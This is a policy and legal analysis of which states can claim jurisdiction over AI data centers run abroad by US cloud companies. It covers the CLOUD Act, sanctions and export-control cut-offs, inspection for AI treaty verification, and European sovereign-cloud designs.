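# Jurisdiction over AI computing hosted abroad by multinational cloud companies

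## Who owns, runs and hosts an AI data center abroad

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds thousands of specialised chips and the power supply and cooling they need. Companies use these sites to train AI models and to run them for customers. Cloud companies rent out the computing over the internet. The largest of them, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, are American firms with sites in many other countries. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and events, and several states can claim it over the same data center abroad.

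Suppose a US company has a cluster of AI chips in Abu Dhabi or in Johor, Malaysia, and another government suspects that someone is using it to train a model that an international agreement forbids. It may be unclear which state has to respond. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Malaysia can send officers into the building, but those officers may have no idea what the chips are computing. The US government can give orders to the company but has no right to enter the building. If the company has rented the chips to a customer from a third country, that customer may be the only party that knows what they are computing.

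The *host state* is the state where the data center is located. The *home state* is the state where the company that owns or runs the data center, or that company's ultimate parent, is registered or headquartered. The *operator* is the company that runs the data center or sells cloud services from it, and it need not own the building or the chips. The *tenant* is the customer that rents the computing and decides what runs on it.

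States' claims to jurisdiction over a data center rest mainly on two principles of international law. The *territorial principle* lets a state regulate what happens on its territory, and the *nationality principle* lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The encyclopedia entry *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) counts companies, ships and aircraft as nationals for this purpose. Governments that want "sovereign" computing have mostly focused on territory and tried to get data centers built at home. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this overlooks the operator, because a foreign government can keep legal power over a data center outside its territory through the company that runs it.

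### The layers of a site

Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, advises governments to map their dependence on foreign suppliers layer by layer, from energy and chips up to data and models. The same method works for a single data center.

The host state's claim to jurisdiction over a data center rests on the land and the power supply. It issues the permits and controls the grid connection, and its police and courts have authority over the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that host governments may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change its operations, and that even close allies' rules do not always suit the United States. Location also exposes a data center to attack by states with no legal claim to it, as when Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026.

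The building may belong to the operator, a local developer or an investor from another country. A foreign owner gives its home state a possible claim to jurisdiction, while a local owner involves no additional state but can give the host government much closer ties to the business.

In Abu Dhabi, for example, the local company G42 funds the large Stargate UAE project, and the American firms OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it on hardware from the US chip designer Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser. Khazna, a G42 unit, is developing the campus, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (June 2026).

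Unlike ships and aircraft, chips have no nationality in international law. The United States bases its claim over American chips abroad on its export rules and on the licence conditions under which the chips leave. Other states have resisted claims of this general type. In 1982 the United States declared an embargo that barred even non-US firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Kamminga recounts that it eventually suspended enforcement after protests and after affected states adopted "blocking statutes", which forbid compliance with a foreign measure. The claim over chips still reaches very far, since Richardson and colleagues found US-designed processors in every AI project whose processors they could identify.

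The operator's home state can claim jurisdiction under the nationality principle. This claim is legally simple but important, because the operator holds the keys, customer accounts and usage logs. The United States, through the CLOUD Act, and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The claim is clearest when a US company runs the site itself. If it works through a subsidiary registered in the host country, the subsidiary has the host state's nationality, and the home state has to reach it through the parent.

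The tenant's home state can claim jurisdiction under the same principle, as can the home state of the model's developer if the developer is not the tenant. If the data concerns people in other countries, their governments may also claim an interest in it. A state where the model later does harm could invoke what Kamminga calls the effects principle, under which a state claims authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory. He notes that states do not agree on the principle's exact contents.

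Most attempts to measure national control over computing count fewer layers than this. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, uses three: how much AI computing is on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centers' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. It leaves out the tenant, the party that decides what the machines do, which is a serious omission for an agreement about the *use* of computing.

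### Making rules abroad and enforcing them there

A claim to jurisdiction differs from the power to act on it, and the classic authority on the difference is the *Lotus* case. The French steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, eight Turkish sailors and passengers died, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it had jurisdiction unless some rule took it away. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, decided for Turkey. *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* records a six-to-six tie, which the President broke.

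The Court held that, in enforcing its law, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. But it left states wide discretion to make rules and to hear cases at home about acts abroad.

The strict rule is still widely accepted. Kamminga calls enforcement abroad without the host state's consent absolutely unlawful, and treats the point as uncontroversial. The permissive rule has lost support. Kamminga reads state practice as requiring a sufficient connection between the state and the conduct it regulates, and Ryngaert, van der Wilt and Santos Vara (2018), in *Jurisdiction*, report that national courts have mostly declined to follow the rule and tend to ask for a recognised link, such as territory or nationality. The disagreement hardly matters for a US cloud company in the Gulf, since nationality is a recognised link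 on either view, but it matters a good deal for a US rule that binds a foreign company merely because it owns American chips.

Under these two rules, Congress may require American cloud companies to record every large training run on their machines anywhere in the world, including those in the Abu Dhabi cluster. If a company refuses, a US court may fine it in the United States, where it has assets to seize. But US officials may not enter the Abu Dhabi site to count chips or shut machines down unless the UAE agrees. The UAE could agree to this. The Netherlands accepted a more unusual arrangement under a 1998 treaty, when it let a Scottish court sit on Dutch soil to try two Libyans for the Lockerbie airliner bombing.

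Digital evidence has somewhat blurred the limits of the ban on enforcement abroad, because a government can order a company on its own soil to retrieve records from a foreign server without sending an official across a border. *Investigative Jurisdiction* (Shurson, 2025) describes how common such orders have become and how awkwardly they fit with that ban. Hacking into a foreign server is harder to defend. UNODC, the United Nations crime office, teaches that unauthorised access to computers in another country can violate that country's sovereignty, even when the purpose is to trace a cyberattack. An inspecting state that was refused entry to a data center in Johor therefore could not lawfully hack into its servers instead. It is less clear whether the operator's permission to log in would be enough without the host state's.

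### Three example sites

Three hypothetical sites, each similar to real ones, make the differences easier to follow.

| Case | Host state | Operator's home state | Tenant's home state | Claim through the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: US-run site in Abu Dhabi | UAE | United States | Varies | United States |
| B: US-run site in Johor | Malaysia | United States | A third state | United States |
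| C: locally owned site | Any state other than the US | Same as host state | Varies | United States |

In Case A the host state and the home state both have strong claims, and they may want different things. This arrangement is ordinary, since Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud all have infrastructure in the UAE. Case B adds a tenant whose government has no authority over the building or the company that runs it, but may be the only government able to question the people who wrote the code. In Case C the United States no longer has authority over the operator, and its only remaining control is the export rules on the chips. Stargate UAE falls between A and C, with local money and a local developer but American operators. In every case, only the host state can send officials inside without asking another state.

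### How much foreign computing US companies run

Richardson and colleagues set out to record who runs the world's AI computing, which earlier surveys had mapped by location. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States. The projects ranged from supercomputers to commercial clouds. For each country, they put a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search tool, and checked its sources by hand. Where it found nothing clear, they searched Google and the trade press. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud service from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

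Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used the reported investment, about $360 billion in total, as a stand-in for computing capacity. An appendix to the preprint, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), breaks the results down by operator:

| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
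| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five projects, but these account for about half of the total value. The Chinese row includes sites inside China. Outside China, Chinese companies ran 6% of the projects and accounted for 1% of the value. One of the paper's headline claims is that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value, but that figure appears to include the whole Chinese share as well as the American one. Without the sites in China, it is about 49%.

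The largest gap in the data is that 36% of project value has no identified operator. American companies' share could therefore be anywhere from 48%, if they run none of it, to 84%, if they run all of it. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. Part of the gap comes from planned sites that have not yet named an operator. Planned sites also count at their announced value whether or not they are finished. About 12% of all projects had been delayed or cancelled or had struggled to find customers, and in Malaysia, the host state of Case B, the figure was 30%. China publishes little about its data centers, which probably makes the American share look larger than it is.

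Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States has a possible legal claim over 76% of the world's computing. They take 54% as the share on US soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%. This estimate deserves less trust than the table because the 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that the big cloud companies favor, and may not hold for computing as a whole. The category of operator is also broad enough to include Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for other companies' machines. An order to such a company will reveal little about what its customers' chips are doing. The researchers say that a legal claim becomes control only if the state can enforce it, the company cooperates and existing agreements allow it.

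The data also predate the Gulf agreements of May 2025, when President Trump announced frontier AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The percentages are good evidence that Case A was already common by value in 2024, but its exact share may have changed since.

### Why inspection raises the question

If governments ever agree to limit how companies train or use the most powerful AI models, each will want to know whether the others are complying. Arms control specialists call this *verification*. Data centers are an obvious place to do it, since frontier training needs large clusters of chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. An operator could do part of the work by keeping logs and comparing the computing a tenant declares with what its machines have used. But someone may still have to enter the data center and count the chips, which requires the host state's consent. A treaty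 would have to settle in advance which state must provide access in Cases A, B and C. Older arms control treaties cover sites abroad with the phrase "jurisdiction or control". As of late 2026, no AI agreement in force requires any state to admit inspectors to a data center.

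## What a home state can order its cloud company to do abroad

Since no agreement obliges host states to admit inspectors, a home state that wants to know what is happening in a foreign data center has to work through the company. US law gives the government two main powers to do this, and officials can use both without leaving the United States. They can order a company to hand over data it holds abroad, and they can order it to stop supplying a customer. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez 2026), an essay on foreign dependence on American technology, calls the power to obtain data the "long arm" and the power to cut off service the "kill switch".

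### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

The main US law on data held abroad, the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018, came out of a drug investigation. In December 2013 federal agents obtained a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer they suspected of trafficking. The warrant rested on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs when US authorities can get stored messages from service providers but did not then mention data held abroad. Microsoft handed over what it had on American servers but refused to produce the emails in its Dublin data center. It argued that the government should go through Ireland, for example under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets one state ask another to collect evidence for it.

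The dispute was over whether the warrant worked like an ordinary warrant or like a subpoena. *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control" for Privacy Issues* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) explains that an ordinary warrant authorises officers to search a place and has limited geographic reach. A subpoena orders the recipient to produce documents, and US courts had enforced subpoenas for records kept abroad since the 1980s. The federal district court in New York decided that this warrant was a hybrid of the two. Microsoft's own staff would collect the emails, so no American officer would search anything in Ireland. When Microsoft still refused to hand over the emails, the court held it in contempt (Justia, *United States v. Microsoft Corp*, 2018).

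In 2016 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling. It reasoned that Congress had chosen the word "warrant" and had given no sign that the law applied outside the United States. Judge Lynch agreed with the result, but he doubted that emails should be beyond the reach of American law just because a company, for its own reasons, stores them abroad. He also doubted that the government should be free to demand any customer's messages from any provider anywhere, and he urged Congress to find a balance.

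Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, a month after the Supreme Court heard argument in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018). The government then obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the Court declared the old dispute moot. The Court therefore never decided where the search takes place, which is the question that matters most to a host state. The government had argued that disclosure happens in the United States, where the company hands over the files, while Microsoft had argued that the warrant made it carry out a search and seizure in Ireland. The Act settled what American law requires, but Congress had no power to decide whether Ireland must accept the American view of where the search takes place.

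### What the Act requires

Section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the central provision, requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose a customer's communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The section covers email and messaging companies and providers of "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code's chapter on stored communications (2018) defines as offering computer storage or processing to the public. That definition fits cloud companies well.

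A company that trains its own model on its own machines in Abu Dhabi has no customer for that run, so under this definition the Act does not apply. Investigators would have to use an ordinary subpoena for the company's own business records.

The government needs stronger grounds to obtain more private data. Under the U.S. Code's section on *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a subpoena is enough for basic facts about a customer, such as name, means of payment, session times and type of service. For more detailed records, the government needs a court order, which it can get only by offering specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. For the contents of messages and files, the Justice Department now asks a judge for a warrant on probable cause. The statute would allow the government to obtain some stored contents without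 a warrant, but the department raised its standard after an appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email.

Lawyers disagree about how much the Act changed. Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, argues that critics mistake it for a new surveillance power, when it left the standards and process unchanged and only made the data's location irrelevant. Hemmings and colleagues also think it mainly confirmed what courts had already decided. Balsillie Papers (2026), a Canadian policy series, objects that US authorities can demand Canadian data from any provider under US jurisdiction without telling the Canadians affected or asking a Canadian judge. Both sides have a point, since American courts apply the same tests as before and the host state's courts have no part in the process. But describing the Act as mainly a confirmation understates the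 change, because the Second Circuit had ruled the other way.

China claims comparable reach over its own companies. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work and makes no exception for data they hold abroad.

### Subsidiaries and local operators

The Act does not define "possession, custody, or control", so whether an order works can depend on how a company organises its foreign business. Hemmings and colleagues studied how US courts read the same phrase in other rules on evidence, and they suggest treating it as two scales, one for the company's legal control over the data and one for its day-to-day control. Full control on either scale is likely to be enough, while a company with neither kind of control will probably not have to produce anything. Between these extremes, courts weigh the facts. They also tend to demand more from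 a party to the case, which has a motive to hide evidence, than from an outsider. A cloud company that receives an order about its tenant is normally an outsider.

Suppose the US company in Case A runs the Abu Dhabi site through a subsidiary registered in the UAE. The US government would address the order to the American parent. If the parent's engineers can open the stored files from the United States, the parent has day-to-day control, regardless of the corporate structure. If only the subsidiary's staff can open them, the government would have to argue that owning the subsidiary gives the parent legal control. Whether a court would agree is harder to predict, and Hemmings and colleagues list the parent-subsidiary relationship among the main issues courts will have to resolve.

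A local operator weakens the order much more. If an Emirati company ran the site and only licensed American software, the American supplier might hold little beyond invoices and support requests, and it could be ordered to hand over only what it held. Several European clouds, covered in the next section, rely on this effect.

Foreign ownership alone does not protect an operator from a US subpoena. In the best-known case on records held abroad, investigators subpoenaed the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, through its Miami branch. An Emirati or Malaysian operator with an American office could be subpoenaed the same way. The risk is much lower for an operator with no presence in the United States, as in most versions of Case C.

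### What an order could obtain from Case A

Suppose US prosecutors suspect that a tenant of the American-run site in Abu Dhabi has committed a crime there. The Act would give them a good deal:

| What they want | What they need | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's identity, payment details, session times, type of service | Subpoena | Available |
| Detailed usage logs, such as how many chips ran for how long | Court order based on specific facts | Available if the operator kept them |
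| Stored files, including model weights | Warrant on probable cause | Available, but unreadable if only the tenant has the key |
| Operator's own inventory of chips | Ordinary subpoena, outside the Act | Probably available |
| An end to the training run | No process under the Act | Not available |

Billing details could let investigators infer what a tenant was doing without seeing its files. A tenant that rented thousands of AI chips continuously for three months, for example, was probably training a large model.

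Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are a less certain case because Congress wrote the rules with email in mind. The statute covers files that a customer sends to a provider and material created "by means of computer processing" of those files. Weights fit the second description fairly well, since the provider's machines produce them from the tenant's data. A tenant's lawyer could argue that weights are not a communication, and the government would answer that section 2713 also covers "other information pertaining to a customer". No well-known ruling settles the question, so a careful prosecutor would get a warrant. Experts could use the weights to measure the model's size and test what it can do, but the usage logs are better evidence of how much computing the tenant used for it.

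Encryption can defeat an order for stored files. If the tenant alone holds the key, Chavez notes, the provider can hand over only scrambled data. This protection is weaker while a program is running, because chips generally have to work on readable data. Confidential computing, which keeps data inaccessible to the operator during processing, is starting to fix this weakness for running trained models, but Chavez considers it incomplete, especially for large-scale training. Encryption also does little to hide billing details and session records.

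The government does not have to notify the tenant when it obtains customer records from the operator or uses a search warrant to obtain contents. Justice Department guidance from 2017 still favors approaching a business customer before its provider, and Daskal wants Congress to make this policy law. The policy would work badly for investigating a secret training run, because asking the tenant first would give it time to delete the evidence.

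Providers contest some orders and sometimes persuade the government to narrow them, but US authorities still obtain some foreign business customers' data. Microsoft disclosed in its report on the second half of 2025 that it had handed over content belonging to a European enterprise customer. Chavez warns that such reports are incomplete, since companies may disclose the number of national security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay.

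### What the Act does not give

The Act gives no official a right to enter or inspect the Abu Dhabi site. It lets company employees collect the data, and it specifically exempts officers from having to be present when a provider carries out a warrant.

The stronger forms of process also require a criminal investigation, and an inspector making routine checks has no suspect and no probable cause. Congress could partly solve this by making breach of an AI agreement a crime, so that prosecutors could seek warrants when they had evidence of a breach. It could also authorise an agency to subpoena basic customer details without any suspicion of crime. Neither change would allow random checks of stored files or let an international inspectorate use these powers, which are limited to American federal and state authorities.

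The Act also does not require a provider to record anything. If the government asks, a provider must preserve its existing evidence for 90 days, and the government can renew the request for another 90. If the provider never logged which jobs ran on which chips, it has no record of that to preserve. This is a serious weakness for verification, because a provider that wanted to protect its tenants could keep fewer logs.

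Finally, the Act only requires providers to preserve, back up and disclose data. A prosecutor who learned from the logs that a forbidden training run was under way could not use the Act to stop it. Congress would have to pass a separate law, which the nationality principle would allow.

Intelligence agencies have broader surveillance powers than prosecutors do. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel a provider to secretly help it monitor foreigners abroad. Chavez reports that the authority lapsed in June 2026 during a fight over its renewal, although collection under existing certifications continues into 2027. Information collected this way might alert the United States to a violation in Abu Dhabi, but it would be awkward to share with other parties to an agreement, who would want to know how the United States got it.

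### When the host state forbids disclosure

An order to disclose data can conflict with a host state's law that forbids disclosure. The CLOUD Act gives providers a special way to raise this conflict, but only in narrow cases. The provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change an order for the contents of communications. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". To qualify, a state must have an executive agreement with the United States under the Act, and its law must give providers similar rights to object.

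Even then, the court may grant the request only if it finds that disclosure would break the foreign law, that the customer is a foreigner living abroad, and that the interests of justice favor a change. To decide the last point, it weighs the interests of both governments, the penalties the company or its employees could face, and whether investigators could get the data in a less damaging way. In the meantime, the provider must preserve the data but usually does not have to hand it over.

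The UAE and Malaysia have no such agreement, so the company could not use this procedure in Cases A and B. It would have to rely on comity, the older judicial practice of giving weight to another state's laws and interests, which Congress expressly left in place. Comity did not protect the bank in the *Bank of Nova Scotia* litigation. A grand jury in a drug investigation subpoenaed customers' records from the bank's branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. Cayman secrecy law required anyone who meant to give confidential information in evidence to apply to the Attorney General first. The American court refused the bank's request to cancel the subpoena and held the bank in contempt. In 1984 the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, weighed the states' interests and sided with the government. It thought that tracing drug money mattered more than the secrecy laws,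 which criminals were using to hide the money.

A tenant in Abu Dhabi might have a somewhat stronger privacy claim than the bank's customers. The Eleventh Circuit gave little weight to privacy in bank records. In the Dublin case, Microsoft argued that a bank may have to produce records of transactions, but not the contents of a customer's safe deposit box. Billing records resemble the bank's transaction records, while model weights look more like the contents of the box. Under the CLOUD Act, this distinction no longer protects weights from disclosure, but a judge balancing interests might still consider it.

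Some disclosure laws also leave room for compromise. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives effect to a foreign court order only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. But in the Microsoft case, the European Commission told the Supreme Court that a company could also lawfully transfer data for important public interests or for its own compelling legitimate interests. The Commission said these exceptions were narrow, but a company could still try to use them to comply with both the foreign order and the GDPR.

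A host state's ban therefore does not cancel an American order. It gives the company an argument in court and a real risk of punishment at home and abroad. Unlike a US judge, the UAE can use its police to stop employees in Abu Dhabi from copying the files. The judge can then only fine the company for failing to do what the UAE has prevented, which would be strange if the company had tried to comply.

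### Executive agreements

Executive agreements under the Act are meant to reduce these conflicts. A foreign state that signs one can send orders directly to American providers, and in return it must lift legal barriers that would stop providers from complying with US orders. The U.S. Code's section on executive agreements requires the Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's consent, to certify that the other state protects privacy and civil liberties. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement, and the Attorney General must review the certification every five years.

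The United States has two CLOUD Act agreements in force, one signed with the United Kingdom in 2019 and one with Australia in 2021. According to Lawfare, they took effect in 2022 and 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* page also lists talks with Canada and the European Union, but Daskal reported in March 2026 that both had stalled. *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, considers an EU agreement unlikely while transatlantic relations remain frozen. In Canada, Balsillie Papers argues for suspending the talks. It notes that the United States can already demand data without an agreement, and argues that signing one would speed up the demands and remove the protection of the treaty process.

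These agreements would be poorly suited to verifying an AI treaty, even if the UAE and Malaysia joined. A foreign order must concern serious crime and identify a specific person, account or device, which rules out a general survey of large training runs. The foreign state also may not issue an order to get information for the US or a third government, so treaty parties could not appoint one member to collect evidence for the rest. The British agreement has caused trouble even when used for its intended purpose. Daskal reports that Britain used it to support a demand that Apple decrypt data, although the statute bars these agreements from creating new decryption duties.

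The Act remains a diplomatic problem for the United States. In a cable of 23 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to answer foreign worries about the Act by 19 December, according to a Reuters report carried by the Romanian news site Digi24 (*Marco Rubio le cere diplomaților săi să apere legea*). He cited a recent debate in Malaysia, the host state of Case B, as a sign that these worries had spread beyond Europe.

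### Cutting off service

Sanctions and export controls can end a service, which the CLOUD Act cannot do. The Treasury Department can sanction a person or organisation, usually under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and American companies must then stop doing business with them. The Commerce Department can bar the supply of American technology to a listed party, a destination, a type of use or a category of user. If the Treasury sanctioned the tenant in Case A, the operator would have to close its account, and the training run would end whether or not the UAE agreed.

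The best-documented case of U.S. sanctions affecting an American technology service involves the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, over an arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and he reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email. It is still not entirely clear who disconnected him. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the Court had made the decision, but later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reports that the company had warned the Court to cut Khan off or lose service completely.

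Export controls produced a much broader cut-off on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received a directive to deny all foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a narrow way of bypassing Fable's safeguards and disputed that this justified a recall. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The administration had reversed the order by early July.

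The Anthropic case concerned access to a model, not a foreign data center, but it shows that the executive branch can remove an AI service from the whole world within hours, and that a company that disagrees will comply first and argue afterwards. Sometimes the threat is enough, as when the Treasury proposed cutting off the Swiss bank MBaer from American banks in February 2026. The next day, Chavez recounts, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, although the Treasury never finalised the measure.

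However, the legal grounds for a cut-off may not match the terms of an AI agreement, so Washington could use these powers against a tenant that had broken no agreement, or decline to use them against one that had. Their use is largely discretionary today. Chavez proposes that, for trusted partners, Washington use them only for listed reasons such as sanctions evasion or the theft of model weights, and only after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. The US promise that the UAE will keep its access to American chips is a political assurance tied to security terms.

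A company can also cut off a customer without a government order. SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet service on its own authority, because it controlled the service. An American operator in Abu Dhabi could likewise suspend a tenant for breaking its terms of use, and it could do so faster than a government that first had to establish the facts. The result might look the same to the tenant, but a host state that objects to a company's own decision can turn to the contract, its own courts or a rival supplier. If the company is obeying an order from Washington, American law overrides the contract, and the host state has to take the matter up with the US government.

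The Khan case falls between these situations because the sanctions named one person, but Microsoft had to work out what they meant for its service to the whole Court. Companies have good reason to read such rules broadly, since the penalty for serving someone under sanctions is usually worse than a lost customer's complaint. An operator in Johor might therefore drop a tenant even though no government had ordered it to.

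Cutting off service can also deprive the home state of its best source of information. If the American operator in Case A leaves the site altogether, the United States loses the staff, logs and customer accounts that the CLOUD Act depends on. The chips would remain in Abu Dhabi, where a local company might be able to get them running again. If the home state wants to keep monitoring the site, it would do better to have the operator suspend the one tenant, preserve the records and stay.

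## European clouds built to keep out US orders

US data orders and service cut-offs both work through American companies, so European governments that want protection from them have tried to reduce what those companies hold, run and supply in European data centers. Sellers and officials call the result a *sovereign cloud*, meaning one whose ownership, staff or technology limits foreign states' legal reach. Three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed EU law.

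When the Commission presented that proposal in June 2026, its executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, Henna Virkkunen, said one aim was that nobody should have a "kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. She also said the CLOUD Act was one reason American providers would struggle to meet the strictest rules. Chavez objects that she was confusing the power to obtain data with the power to stop a service. A design that keeps data away from American prosecutors may do nothing for a customer whose software supplier has to stop serving it, so each design needs testing against both powers.

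| Design | Shares | Administrator access | Encryption keys | Software updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud with European controls (Microsoft, Google) | US parent | US company's staff, with some European oversight | Customer, if it chooses | US parent |
| Separate EU company (AWS European Sovereign Cloud) | Amazon, through a German company | AWS employees living in the EU | Customer, if it chooses | AWS |
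| European operator with a US licence (Bleu, S3NS, Delos) | European companies | European operator | Operator or customer | US licensor, through the operator |

### European staff and customer-held keys

In the lightest design, the American company still owns and operates the cloud. Microsoft has promised European oversight of its operations there, encryption with keys that customers hold, and legal challenges to any order to suspend its European services. According to Chavez, Microsoft has also committed to keeping a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if Washington forced the company to stop its services there. Google sells software controls on its own infrastructure, and stricter versions that local partners run or that have no outside connection.

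Customer-held encryption keys are the only safeguard that makes much difference against a US order for data. Employing staff in Europe offers little protection because the American parent company can tell them to collect a file. If only the customer holds the keys, investigators cannot read that file, although the keys protect little during a training run.

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. When asked, he said he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data, entrusted to it through public contracts, to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said this had never happened.

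His answer followed from American law, and an honest representative of any US cloud company would have had to give a similar one. It is weaker evidence of how often American authorities actually obtain such data. AWS reports that since 2020, when it began publishing the figure, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States (AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*). Microsoft's report on the second half of 2025 shows that the number is not zero for every provider. Limits on reporting national security demands also make such figures inconclusive.

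Customer-held keys do not protect against a cut-off, since a customer who can decrypt its files still cannot use a service that has closed its account. Microsoft's promise to go to court might delay a cut-off. The Swiss copy of the code would be useful only to a partner that already had the machines, the engineers and the permission to run it, and it would start to go out of date once Microsoft stopped updating it.

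The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) grades cloud services for public purchasing. At its second-lowest level, SEAL-1, which seems close to this situation, EU law formally applies but authorities have limited practical means to enforce it. A US cloud with good European controls might deserve a higher grade, but it is still right to ask whether authorities can enforce EU law as well as whether it applies.

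### A separate European company that Amazon owns

Amazon went further in January 2026, when it launched the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, with its first group of data centers in Germany. A new German parent company owns three German subsidiaries. One employs the staff, another owns and operates the infrastructure, and the third holds the certificates that prove to other computers that the service is genuine. Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough* compares the arrangement to an independent company that buys from AWS, but notes that Amazon ultimately owns it.

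Customers of the new cloud also need a separate account that does not work in other AWS regions. Only AWS employees living in the EU control daily operations, and AWS is gradually restricting these jobs to EU citizens. An advisory board oversees sovereignty, but three of its five members are Amazon employees, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*.

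The structure would give Amazon a better argument against a data order than Microsoft's design gives Microsoft. AWS says that only the European cloud's operators in the EU can access customers' content and the metadata customers create. If so, Amazon's engineers in Seattle have no day-to-day control, and prosecutors would have to rely on Amazon's legal control over a German subsidiary.

AWS says the managing directors of its German company must act in that company's interest. But the company is a GmbH, a form of limited company whose shareholders can instruct and dismiss the managing directors, so Amazon keeps considerable control. The directors may refuse an instruction to break the law, so they could decline by citing the GDPR's limits on foreign court orders. Amazon would then tell the American judge that it had tried to comply. No US court has yet decided whether that would be enough,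 and a judge might suspect a company of deliberately making itself unable to comply.

AWS puts more weight on engineering than on corporate structure. It says that its operators have no technical means of seeing customer data in several of its core services, and that it can answer legal requests only where it has the technical ability. It cites a review of the hardware and software that separate customers from operators, carried out by NCC Group, a security firm it hired. This is a serious protection, but Amazon both designed and maintains the barrier, so customers depend on it not to change the design.

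AWS claims that its European cloud has no critical dependencies on infrastructure outside the EU, so the cloud should keep running for some time if someone abroad tried to switch it off. Incorporation in Germany may also help against sanctions. Most US sanctions programmes bind American persons and their foreign branches but do not directly bind a subsidiary incorporated abroad, so the German company might be able to keep a sanctioned customer if no American took part. Export controls are harder to escape because they apply to the technology itself, so the Commerce Department could forbid AWS to send software updates to Germany, whichever company received them.

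Amazon promises European customers the same range of services as elsewhere (Amazon's *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure*), so its worldwide engineering teams almost certainly write most of the software. AWS has said that staff of the European cloud will have access to a copy of the source code for emergencies. They could probably keep the service running, but they would have to find and fix security flaws in a very large body of code without the people who wrote most of it.

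### European operators that run American software

France's policy was to use American cloud technology without American companies operating it. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2025) reports that in 2021 the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said Google and Microsoft could supply cloud services for sensitive public uses only by licensing their technology to French companies. Chander calls the underlying requirement "immunity from foreign jurisdiction". It adds local ownership to the older demand that companies store data inside the country.

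Several companies now follow this model. Orange, the French telecoms company, and Capgemini, a French IT services company, own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud. Thales, a French defence and technology company, controls S3NS, which uses Google's cloud. In Germany, the software company SAP owns Delos, which offers Microsoft's cloud to public authorities.

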